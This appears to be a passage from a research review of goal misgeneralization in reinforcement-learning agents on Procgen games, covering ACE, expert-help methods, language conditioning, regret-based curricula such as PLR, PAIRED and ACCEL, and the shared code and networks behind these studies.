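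Training the 15-layer network on Heist would test the effect of architecture. If that network had separate channels for each key, this would suggest that the small network shares them because it lacks capacity. Training the small network on mazes with one target and on otherwise identical mazes with several would test the effect of the task. A version of Heist with the keys in random order would also help, because the colour of the next key would no longer reveal how much of the level is left. Each of these tests would need several agents. The thesis covers one game and one compressed architecture, and most of its results come from a single checkpoint. The negative regions appeared in other checkpoints too, but the roles of particular channels drifted during training.

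*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer agent in Craftax, a survival game that also has many goals. Researchers could partly redirect the agent's reflexes to other goals, but they found no long-range planning that they could redirect in the same way. Because both the game and the network differ from those in the Heist study, comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of the game from that of the architecture.

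Heist is also limited in what it can reveal about goals. The remaining keys and locks are on the screen, so an agent can work out its next target from the image alone, without storing a goal anywhere. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a set-up without this shortcut, in a small MiniGrid game with coloured keys. Training alternates between rewarding the purple key and rewarding the blue one while the levels stay the same, so the difference between the two goals can only be in the agent's weights. By the end of each training phase, the agent usually earned an average of 0.9 to 0.95 out of a possible 1 for the current key. The next step, which had not yet begun, was to look for the two goals in saved copies of the network and, ideally, to edit the weights so that the agent would go for a key it had never been trained to pursue, such as a yellow one.

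## Correcting the goal with unlabelled levels, language or expert help

Besides editing its network, researchers can change what a trained agent pursues by supplying information that its reward left out. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the training levels does this, but the designer must already know what to vary. Other researchers have let the agent explore the new levels without rewards, let it ask an expert for help, or described the task to it in words.

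### Two readings of the same reward

*CoinRun*, the 2023 paper that compared a trained agent with one that just keeps moving right, comes from Aligned AI, a startup in Oxford. Its remedy is a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which works in five stages:

1. An agent trains on ordinary levels, and the program collects situations that brought a reward and situations that didn't. Each record contains the last two images, which show how the player is moving, and a grey bar whose shade encodes the action.
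2. The agent explores 50 levels with the coin in a random place, moving mainly right. It saves the images from the first 50 steps of each level and gets no reward.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old records and produces two candidate reward functions. One turned out to pay for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one high-scoring image for each function and picks the one that shows the correct goal.
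5. The agent trains for 100,000 more steps in levels with displaced coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two functions. The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels with displaced coins.

| Agent | Information beyond ordinary training | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No training at all | 55.50 |
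| Standard | None | 59.13 |
| Prudent ACE | Unlabelled levels | 65.42 |
| ACE | Unlabelled levels and one human choice | 71.70 |

The baseline picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down together. The standard agent scores 3.63 percentage points above this baseline, and the ACE agent scores 16.20 points above it, more than four times the standard agent's lead. The researchers find it plausible that the standard agent's lead comes from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, and they watched it play to check. In one level, it jumps against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

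That agent is clearly not pursuing the coin, but the 3.63 points are a poor measure of how much coins attract it in general. A trained agent should survive far more often than one that presses buttons at random, and so pass more coins, yet it collects hardly any more. It may miss a larger share of the coins it passes, perhaps by jumping over them. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin test avoids this problem because the agent's skill stays the same.

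The fourfold improvement depends on the same baseline. Compared directly with the standard agent, ACE gained 12.57 points, equal to about 31% of the levels that agent had missed.

### How ACE finds a second hypothesis

The researchers called ACE proprietary and did not publish the algorithm behind the third stage. Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) described a version for image and text classifiers. It trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled data but disagree on some of the unlabelled data.

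Suppose that two classifiers each look at a CoinRun image and give a probability, p₁ or p₂, that the situation earns a reward. Both train on the labelled images in the usual way. For every unlabelled image x, the program also calculates how likely it is that the first classifier answers "reward" and the second "no reward":

p₁(x) · (1 − p₂(x))

If the classifiers give 0.6 and 0.3 for an image, the result is 0.42. If they give 0.95 and 0.90, it is only 0.095. The program picks the k images with the highest results and adds this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

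−(1/k) · Σ [log p₁(x) + log(1 − p₂(x))]

On these images, training pushes p₁ towards 1 and p₂ towards 0. A matching term does the reverse on images where the second classifier is more likely to answer "reward". Slight initial differences between the classifiers therefore grow into two distinct rules. Earlier methods train the classifiers to disagree, or to be statistically independent, across all the unlabelled data, while ACE trains them to disagree on only a minority of the images.

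The number k depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two rules differ. The user must supply a lower bound for this rate. With a bound of 10% and the 2,500 images that 50 levels of 50 steps could provide, the program would pick 125 images for each kind of disagreement. But taking the coin ends a CoinRun level, so the agent can take it at most 50 times in 50 levels. The program would have to fill the rest of that group with images on which the rules agree. The CoinRun agent must have used a bound below 10%, a different selection of images or a different algorithm.

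Daniels and colleagues found that the choice of bound affects accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ordinary training reached 51.1% accuracy, ACE with a bound of 0.1 reached 53.9%, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached 70.9%. They suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse, but acknowledge that their cut-off for "clearly worse" is ad hoc. They also warn that the classifiers can learn to disagree about some unrelated feature, in which case neither may have learned the intended rule.

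Other methods of this kind have similar weaknesses. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. also train several hypotheses, then choose one using extra information, such as a few labels from the new data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the best learning algorithm for these methods depends on the unlabelled data, and that using the second-best one can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Training more hypotheses did not fix this.

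### How much of CoinRun ACE solves

The 2023 paper, subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", claims in its abstract that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent agent, but reaching 71.70% also required a person to say which of two situations should earn the reward. That choice is a single bit of information, but it resolves the ambiguity that the training reward left.

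Kahn's (2023) Fortune report, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, leaves out this human choice and describes ACE as testing which hypothesis better accounts for the new data. Unlabelled levels can't show whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end, because both fit every reward the agent has received. Kahn also reports that the agent needed 50 examples with displaced coins, but these are only the levels it explored to form its hypotheses. It then trained for another 100,000 steps, which would be roughly 1,000 episodes of average length.

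Using ACE before deployment therefore requires access to the changed environment, a safe way to practise in it, and someone who can recognize the right goal in a picture. Stuart Armstrong, the company's chief technology officer, told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples. The company wanted an agent that gets the goal right the first time it meets an unfamiliar situation, which this one doesn't do.

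The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. The researchers do not separate the levels where it died or got stuck from those where it went past the coin, and they do not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how many of these failures are due to goal misgeneralization. Individual levels do show a change of goal. The ACE agent jumps back for a coin that the standard agent leaves behind, and it heads straight for a coin with monsters behind it, while the standard agent stays stuck on the left. This is good evidence that the method can correct a goal in one game where two simple hypotheses cover the possibilities, but it is not enough to say that the method solves goal misgeneralization.

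The prudent agent also has a problem when its two goals conflict. Since taking the coin ends the level, it can satisfy both reward functions only by running to the far end first and then coming back for the coin. That may be one reason it scored lower than the agent that relied on a human choice.

### Asking an expert

An agent could also keep its mistaken goal but hand over control whenever it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained a "weak" agent with PPO on ordinary levels and an "expert" agent on levels with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the action at each step where a measure of the weak agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold.

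Five of the measures use the probabilities that the weak agent gives to its actions:

- the probability of its most probable action;
- the probability of the action it actually drew;
- the raw scores (logits) behind each of these two probabilities, which give two more measures;
- the entropy, −Σ p·log p, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many actions.

The researchers set the thresholds by recording each measure on ordinary levels. An agent with a threshold at the 20th percentile asks for help when its confidence falls below the value that it fell below in 20% of training steps. The researchers did not subtract a penalty for help from the reward, because the appropriate penalty varies so much between applications. They compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help.

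With all five measures, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. The measures did not differ significantly in their results. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when it came upon the coin in the middle of the level.

The researchers then looked for unusual observations instead of uncertain actions. They used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores an input as more anomalous the further it lands from the centre. On raw images this worked barely better than the action measures, possibly because a coin covers so few pixels. It worked clearly better on the activations of the weak agent's second-to-last layer.

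None of these methods beat asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at each step did significantly better than the five action measures and about as well as Deep SVDD. Random asking spreads the expert's help over the whole level, so some of it arrives before the agent has passed the coin. The improvement over playing alone doesn't by itself show that the agent recognizes unfamiliar situations, because if the expert makes 30% of the moves, the agent will probably get more coins anyway.

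### Why an agent with the wrong goal may not ask

The action measures show uncertainty about which action to take, which is different from uncertainty about the goal. Suppose an agent that has learned to go right meets a coin in an unusual place, such as a ledge, and gives three moves probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is about 0.39. At a wall where the level has unexpectedly failed to end, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with an entropy of about 1.09. A threshold between these values makes the agent ask for help at the wall but not at the coin, where going right is still the best way to reach the right-hand end.

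To see how well an agent could do if it chose better when to ask for help, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves. At each step, these policies chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Both did far better than every other method and better than the expert playing alone, so the weak agent and the expert must each have had skills that the other lacked.

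One policy received the raw image as input and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the weak agent's internal features and requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second policy tended to request help near ledges, where many of the coins lay, so it got help in useful places without responding to the coin.

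The result supports only the claim that this policy did not learn to exploit any coin signal in the layer the researchers used. They conclude more broadly that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Training a probe to detect the coin in each layer of the weak agent would test that conclusion more directly. Hilton's team found a coin feature in an earlier layer of its own CoinRun agent. If later layers discard information about the coin because the wall already predicts the reward, a detector that reads an earlier layer might do better.

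This remedy needs no access to the new levels before deployment, because the thresholds for asking for help are set on ordinary levels, but it needs an expert who knows the intended goal and can take over at any step. It also doesn't fix the most important failure here, in which an agent that is confident in the wrong goal runs past the coin before asking for help.

### Putting a price on help

A follow-up by much the same team added a cost for help and many more games. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark with 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen. Each step under the expert's control costs

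α · (expert's average score per episode) / (expert's average number of steps)

where α is between 0 and 1. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help costs 0.05 points, and handing over a whole episode costs about 5. The researchers tried several values of α and combined the results into one score.

They also had to choose thresholds without seeing the test levels or the expert. To do this, they rehearsed on the training levels, with the fully trained agent standing in for the expert and a less trained copy standing in for the agent that needs help. Methods that used this rehearsal did best in 14 of the 19 environments. No single method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, was again among the strong methods.

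We can learn little about mistaken goals from these results, because the CoinRun test in YRC-Bench changes the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin. The rehearsal would also prepare an agent poorly for a displaced coin. The half-trained copy plays worse than the full agent, but in ordinary levels neither one's mistakes can show whether it has learned to reach the coin or the right-hand end. The rehearsal therefore teaches an agent when to ask for help with a difficult jump. Measures based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD had done better with displaced coins. Which signal works better may depend on whether the agent lacks a skill or has the wrong goal.

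### Describing the task in words

If a reward fits several goals, a designer could tell the agent which one to pursue. Starace took this approach in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. Starace links goal misgeneralization to *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies success for its cause, and tries to reduce the confusion by specifying the task better. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the code under BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which agents follow instructions in simple English.

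A language-conditioned policy receives an instruction along with the image, so its action probabilities can depend on both. But adding the instruction "get the coin" to every CoinRun level would achieve little by itself. Because the instruction would never change, a policy could ignore it, run to the right and still earn full reward.

Instructions can only matter if the agent has to read them. Suppose the instruction is to reach the coin in some training levels, a crate in others and a particular ledge in others, all in the same layouts. Running right would then fail in many levels, and the agent would have to connect words with things on the screen. But if the coin were always at the right-hand end, the agent could still learn "coin" as a name for that end. To rule this out, the coin must also appear elsewhere, or the agent must get the word's meaning from another source, such as a model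 trained on text and images. A designer therefore needs a varied set of tasks with instructions before deployment, and even then the agent may attach a word to the wrong feature.

Language can also help find levels where two goals would diverge. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) have a large language model analyse an agent's policy during training and identify situations where it might fail. The agent then plays in those situations, and a reward model learns from the language model's preferences about the agent's behaviour. For CoinRun, a language model might suggest moving the coin. Someone must still be able to build the suggested levels, and the method doesn't remove misleading cues that the language model overlooks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead uses regret-based training,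 in which the training algorithm itself searches for such levels.

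## Choosing training levels by regret

Researchers first had training algorithms choose levels so that agents would learn faster and do better on unseen levels. A level drawn at random may teach an agent nothing, because the agent has already mastered it or has no chance of solving it. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) had agents return more often to levels they could still learn from, and tested this on all 16 Procgen games. Later methods look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. These can include levels where a mistaken goal leads the agent away from the reward.

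### Replaying surprising levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) needs no control over how the generator builds a level. It only has to be able to load a level again from its seed. After each episode, the program gives the level a score:

S = (1/T) · Σ |δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …|, summed over the steps t

Here T is the number of steps, and the sum between the bars is the advantage that PPO computes from the critic's errors δ, discounting later errors by a factor of γλ per step. The score is therefore the average size of the advantage, whether results were better or worse than the critic's estimate.

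The score is low both in levels the agent has mastered and in levels it has no chance of solving, because the critic correctly predicts the outcome. It is highest in levels at the limit of the agent's ability, so the replayed levels should become harder as the agent improves. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel observed this in two MiniGrid games whose levels have known difficulties.

Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. For a replay, it picks level i with probability

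Pᵢ = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The level with the highest score has rank 1, c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the agent last played level i. The second term gives more weight to levels that the agent hasn't played for a while, whose scores may be out of date. On Procgen, β and ρ were both 0.1. This makes the exponent 10, so the second-ranked level gets 1/1,024 of the top-ranked level's weight. The top-ranked level accounts for about 90% of replays until a new score lowers its rank.

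On its own, PLR raised the average score on unseen levels by 28% over ordinary PPO. Combined with UCB-DrAC, the data-augmentation method, it raised the score by 76%. PLR alone had little effect in three of the games that researchers have used to study goals. It raised the score from 8.6 to 8.8 in CoinRun and from 2.8 to 2.9 in Heist, and made no difference in Maze. The combined method scored 4.9 in Heist, well above the 3.15 of Keshari's random player.

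### From surprise to regret

A critic can be surprised in a level where the agent has nothing left to gain. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing levels by *regret* instead:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return

The return is the total discounted reward of an episode. In the general problem, called *unsupervised environment design*, a designer lists what can vary, such as the positions of walls and the goal, and a program chooses levels in response to the agent's progress.

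Take a mouse that always runs to one corner of a maze and ignores cheese elsewhere. Leaving discounting aside, its regret in three mazes is:

| Maze | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual training method, *domain randomization*, draws all three kinds of maze at fixed rates, regardless of how the mouse plays. A program that looks for the mouse's lowest return can't distinguish the second maze from the third, because the return is equally low in both, and Dennis and colleagues point out that such programs tend to build unsolvable levels. Choosing levels by regret is the only one of the three approaches that singles out the second maze. The approaches correspond to older rules for making decisions without knowing the odds, which Dennis and colleagues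 trace to Laplace, Wald and Savage.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, a program called the *adversary* builds a level, and both agents play it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average. The adversary and the second agent train to increase this number, while the first agent trains to reduce it. The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable level, because both agents fail.

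If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, the first agent has a *minimax regret* policy, which makes its highest regret on any level as small as possible. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, showed that level replay can have the same guarantee after two changes. The score must estimate regret, and the agent must learn only from replayed levels, playing new random levels just to score them. Otherwise the agent can gain reward in typical levels at the expense of its worst case. If a share p of training uses replayed levels, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to

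2 · (highest return − lowest return) · (1 − p)

If returns lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 1 when p = 0.5, which guarantees nothing, and 0 when p = 1. The modified method, robust PLR, learned from less data than the original but did better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks.

Replay can only use levels the generator has already produced. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to replayed levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret, so one useful level can lead to many similar ones.

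### Levels that distinguish two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues applied these methods to mistaken goals. They first defined which levels can correct such a goal.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on such a level does not favor either goal.

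A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. One such policy is enough, because other proxy-optimal policies may get the cheese by chance, for example if it lies on their way to the corner. When C is above zero, some levels fit neither definition, because some proxy-optimal policies fall short there, but none by more than C.

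A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In Langosco and colleagues' basic CoinRun experiment, α was 0.

### Why a rare level can be enough

The two training objectives treat rare levels differently. *Maximum expected value*, used in domain randomization, maximizes the average return over the training levels. *Minimax expected regret* minimizes the regret on whatever mix of levels an adversary chooses against the policy. Real training never reaches either optimum exactly, so the theorems allow a shortfall of up to ε.

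The first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that α is no larger than ε. Some policy then comes within ε of the best average return in training, but in deployment pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than β·C short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 equally likely training mazes and somewhere else in the last one. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return of 0.999, against a maximum of 1. If training stops once the average return is within 0.001 of the maximum, it can stop with this mouse. If the cheese is then away from the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, the mouse's average return falls to 0.1.

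The proof generalizes this arithmetic. Pursuing the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in the others, so the average loss in training is at most α.

The second theorem states that every policy within ε of the minimax expected regret is within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of the available levels deployment contains. In the example, the adversary can choose the odd maze every time, which gives the corner-seeking mouse a regret of 1. A mouse that always gets the cheese has no regret in any maze, so the minimax regret is zero. If ε is 0.001, the corner-seeking mouse's regret is 1,000 times the allowed amount. This is true whether the generator produces the odd maze one time in a thousand or one time in a million, because the adversary decides how often it appears.

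The first theorem shows only that a mistaken goal is possible. A mouse that always gets the cheese also satisfies the training objective, and inductive biases determine whether training produces that mouse or one with the mistaken goal.

The second theorem follows almost directly from the definition of its objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy is within ε of the best return on every mix of levels if and only if it is within ε of the minimax expected regret. The objective therefore rules out incompetence as well as mistaken goals. This makes it harder to achieve, because losing at most 0.001 in the worst maze is a much stricter requirement than losing 0.001 on average.

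### Agents that see only part of a level

The clean form of the second theorem also requires the policy to have full information about the level. CoinRun's scrolling screen doesn't provide this.

Suppose two levels look identical at a fork, but the prize is out of sight to the left in one and to the right in the other, and a wrong turn earns nothing. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5 in each, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. The objective therefore permits a regret of 0.5 in every other level, so an agent could miss half of all displaced coins without increasing its worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this unavoidable regret to their guarantee, which becomes weak if the adversary can choose such levels but they are rare in deployment.

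The 2024 paper *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* had already described the resulting problem in training. Once the agent's regret is as low as the unavoidable limit in every level, the adversary selects only levels where no improvement is possible, and learning stalls even though the agent could still improve elsewhere. The paper proposes a refined objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect a similar refinement to repair their guarantee, but they have not tested it in games where the view is limited.

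### Three small mazes

Their experiments use simplified versions of games that Langosco and colleagues had adapted from Procgen:

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. (In the original corner maze, it was the top right.)
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the dish, and reaching either object ends the episode.
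- In *Keys and Chests*, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal values keys for their own sake.

Each maze is 13 by 13 squares, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent receives one grid of zeros and ones for each kind of object instead of a picture, so an object can't vanish when the image shrinks. The researchers wrote the games in JAX, a library that runs many copies of a computation in parallel on a graphics processor. A domain-randomization run of 200 million steps took about 40 minutes, compared with about 30 hours for the original CoinRun agent, though on different hardware.

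The open-source library *jaxgmg* has JAX versions of all three games under the same names, and of other games such as Monster World and Follow Me. On a laptop, its Cheese in the Corner runs at 3.2 million steps per second with simple grids and about 50,000 with colour images. The library is unfinished, and its built-in PPO trainer supports only Cheese in the Corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with α set to 0, 100%, and values from 0.001% to 10%. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, using PPO and an IMPALA-style network throughout. They ran each regret-based method once with estimated regret and once with exact regret, which they could calculate because the mazes are small. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

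### How rare the useful levels can be

In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that displacing the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried, removed most of the problem. The new results show that a small share is not always enough.

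When 1% of levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese, and some methods succeeded with fewer such levels. The most successful combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. At that lowest share, the training settings suggest that a run would draw roughly 1.6 million new levels from the generator, only about 16 of them distinguishing. Replay and edits apparently turned these few into enough training material. The simplest combination, robust PLR with estimated regret, was the least reliable of the regret-based methods overall.

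Two checks support the claim that the failing agents had a mistaken goal and weren't just incompetent. In the two cheese games, all agents did well on ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels the agents that missed the cheese tended to reach the corner or the dish instead. The researchers also found that, in nearly all cases, the regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, as expected from the theory.

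Longer training can partly substitute for choosing levels by regret. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped preferring the dish after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, these agents performed worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. These longer comparisons used three runs per setting.

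The result also depends on how easily the agent can see the proxy. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier for the network to use. When only one grid marked the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made domain randomization much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold is therefore specific to this setup and would change if the same maze were presented differently.

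In another variation, the distinguishing levels had the cheese in a region around the corner, much like the training levels for the series of networks that Turner's team studied. Domain randomization failed for every size of that region. The regret-based methods sometimes, but not always, produced mice that found cheese anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimizes the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels this adversary stored were unsolvable at most values of α, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents learned to play neither ordinary nor distinguishing levels well, which confirms the earlier warning by Dennis and colleagues.

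### When the estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The same method was robust when it used exact regret, so the inaccurate estimate caused the poor result.

All the practical estimates replace the best possible return with something the program can observe. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues used two. *Positive value loss* is like the original PLR score but counts only pleasant surprises. An agent that never comes across the cheese has none, so the score would be near zero however large its regret. *MaxMC* takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtracts the critic's forecast, averaged over the episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a close relative of MaxMC:

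estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − average return of the current policy

This works if the agent has succeeded at least once by luck. A mouse on its way to the corner will sometimes run into the cheese, and one such success is enough to show how much return it usually misses. In Keys and Chests, a high return requires opening several chests quickly, and distinguishing levels have only three chests.

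Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.9, the agent's record is 1.9 and its current average is 1.8. The true regret is 1.1, but the estimate is 0.1. In an ordinary level with a record of 2.9 and an average of 2.4, the estimate is 0.5. The adversary will replay the ordinary level, although the agent has more to learn from the first.

ACCEL suffered more from this than robust PLR did. The researchers suggest that the biased estimates misdirected ACCEL more because it has more freedom to create levels. Another possible reason is that an edited level starts with no record of past successes.

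The program computes exact regret in the cheese games by finding the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. This separates estimation errors from other errors, but it isn't a practical remedy, since a designer who can compute perfect play in every level has little need to train an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a second agent to estimate the best return, as PAIRED does. That could fail if the second agent learns the same mistaken goal, because it would miss the same cheese and the estimated regret would be zero.

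Better estimates don't remove every failure. Maps of the mouse's success at each cheese position show "blind spots" that remained after regret-based training, though each map comes from a single agent.

Newer work on curricula still uses many of the same methods. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes PLR's mixture of scores and staleness, and calls the critic's one-step surprise a simple, effective score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses PLR's rule to select levels, and lists positive value loss and MaxMC as typical scores. Both scores depend on what the agent has already achieved, so a curriculum built on them could overlook the same levels ACCEL missed in Keys and Chests.

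### Two assumptions

Regret-based training depends on someone being able to produce distinguishing levels before deployment. If α is zero, robust PLR has no distinguishing levels to amplify, so it can't correct an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. The main version of ACCEL also fails when α is zero, because its edits move walls and the mouse but never the cheese. They can multiply existing distinguishing levels but can't create the first one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with α at zero.

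A designer still had to decide that the cheese could move. This takes less foresight than moving the coin by hand in a chosen share of levels, because the designer can list everything that might vary without guessing which feature will mislead the agent. The adversary then finds the combinations that matter. If no such levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other methods, such as having the agent ask an expert for help.

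The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. In these mazes, a few lines of code are enough to reward the agent for reaching the cheese wherever it is. In a more complicated task, a designer is most likely to get the reward wrong in unusual situations, and regret-based training would then amplify the mistake. Suppose the reward is wrong in one level out of a thousand. Domain randomization would give that level little weight, but an agent pursuing the intended goal would have high regret there, so the adversary would replay the level until the agent learned the wrong behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels.

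They are optimistic about more capable systems because a better learner should also be a better adversary, more likely to find or build the rare levels that expose a mistaken goal. This argument depends on both assumptions. A stronger adversary would also be better at finding levels where the reward itself is wrong.

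## The code, trained networks and funding that made reuse possible

Before Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their own fast versions of three games, most researchers worked with code that others had published, and several studied networks that others had trained. Much of this shared material came from a few people at OpenAI and from two programmes that help people start doing AI safety research.

### Games that others could change

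According to Ecosyste.ms, Procgen has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. The games are written in C++, and OpenAI notes that the code specific to one game is often under 300 lines. A researcher who wants to move the coin therefore has only a short file to understand. Such changes are almost impossible in Gym Retro, OpenAI's earlier library for playing old console games. Procgen can also run more than four times as fast, and it doesn't need a graphics processor.

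Procgen has other features that are useful for experiments on goals. Settings can turn the backgrounds black or replace the pictures of objects with plain rectangles. A program can save and reload the complete state of a game, so a researcher can return to the same moment repeatedly. The guide also explains how to pass information from a game to the researcher's program, using the number of keys the player holds in Heist as an example.

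OpenAI left known bugs in place so that new results would stay comparable with published ones. In Jumper, for instance, about 7% of levels end after a single action because the player starts on top of an obstacle or the goal.

### From one group to the next

Jacob Hilton, one of the four authors OpenAI lists for Procgen, also led the 2020 study of what a CoinRun agent sees. His team published the weights of the study's main network, the edited networks, the networks trained on different numbers of levels, and networks for all 16 Procgen games. It also published its analysis code and an interactive display for every convolutional layer. Hilton later helped Koch's team use these tools.

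Koch and Langosco had independently thought of demonstrating goal misgeneralization in an experiment. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on safety research projects, brought them together with their co-authors. Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen and came up with the CoinRun experiment. Langosco and Jacob Pfau modified the games, which the team published as *procgenAISC*. The team's training code, *train-procgen-pytorch*, builds on a repository that H. Lee released in 2020. Max Chiswick, one of the camp's organizers, helped adapt it and worked with Sharkey on the CoinRun agent with memory.

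David Krueger joined the project after the preprint and proposed varying the size of the region where the cheese could lie. This experiment produced a series of trained maze networks, and Turner's group studied 15 of them, one for each region size from 1×1 to 15×15. Ulisse Mini and colleagues concentrated on the 5×5 network because it had learned a mistaken goal and was large enough to be hard to understand, while the game is easy for people to follow. They released their data and their own code, *procgen-tools*. Mini also built an editor for making and changing mazes.

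The table lists the main cases of reuse.

| Material | Released by | Reused by |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | OpenAI | Langosco and colleagues, who modified them |
| CoinRun network and analysis tools | Hilton's team | Koch and Langosco, on levels with displaced coins |
| Design of the five-layer network | Hilton's team | The Cape Town study of Heist |
| Modified games and training code | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek |
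| Maze networks | Langosco and colleagues | Mini and colleagues; Trim and Grayston |

### What a trained network saves

Each maze network trained for 200 million steps. Langosco and colleagues report that a run took about 30 hours on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is about 1,850 steps per second, including playing and learning. A person would need 154 days of nonstop play to take as many steps at 15 per second, the speed OpenAI expects of a human.

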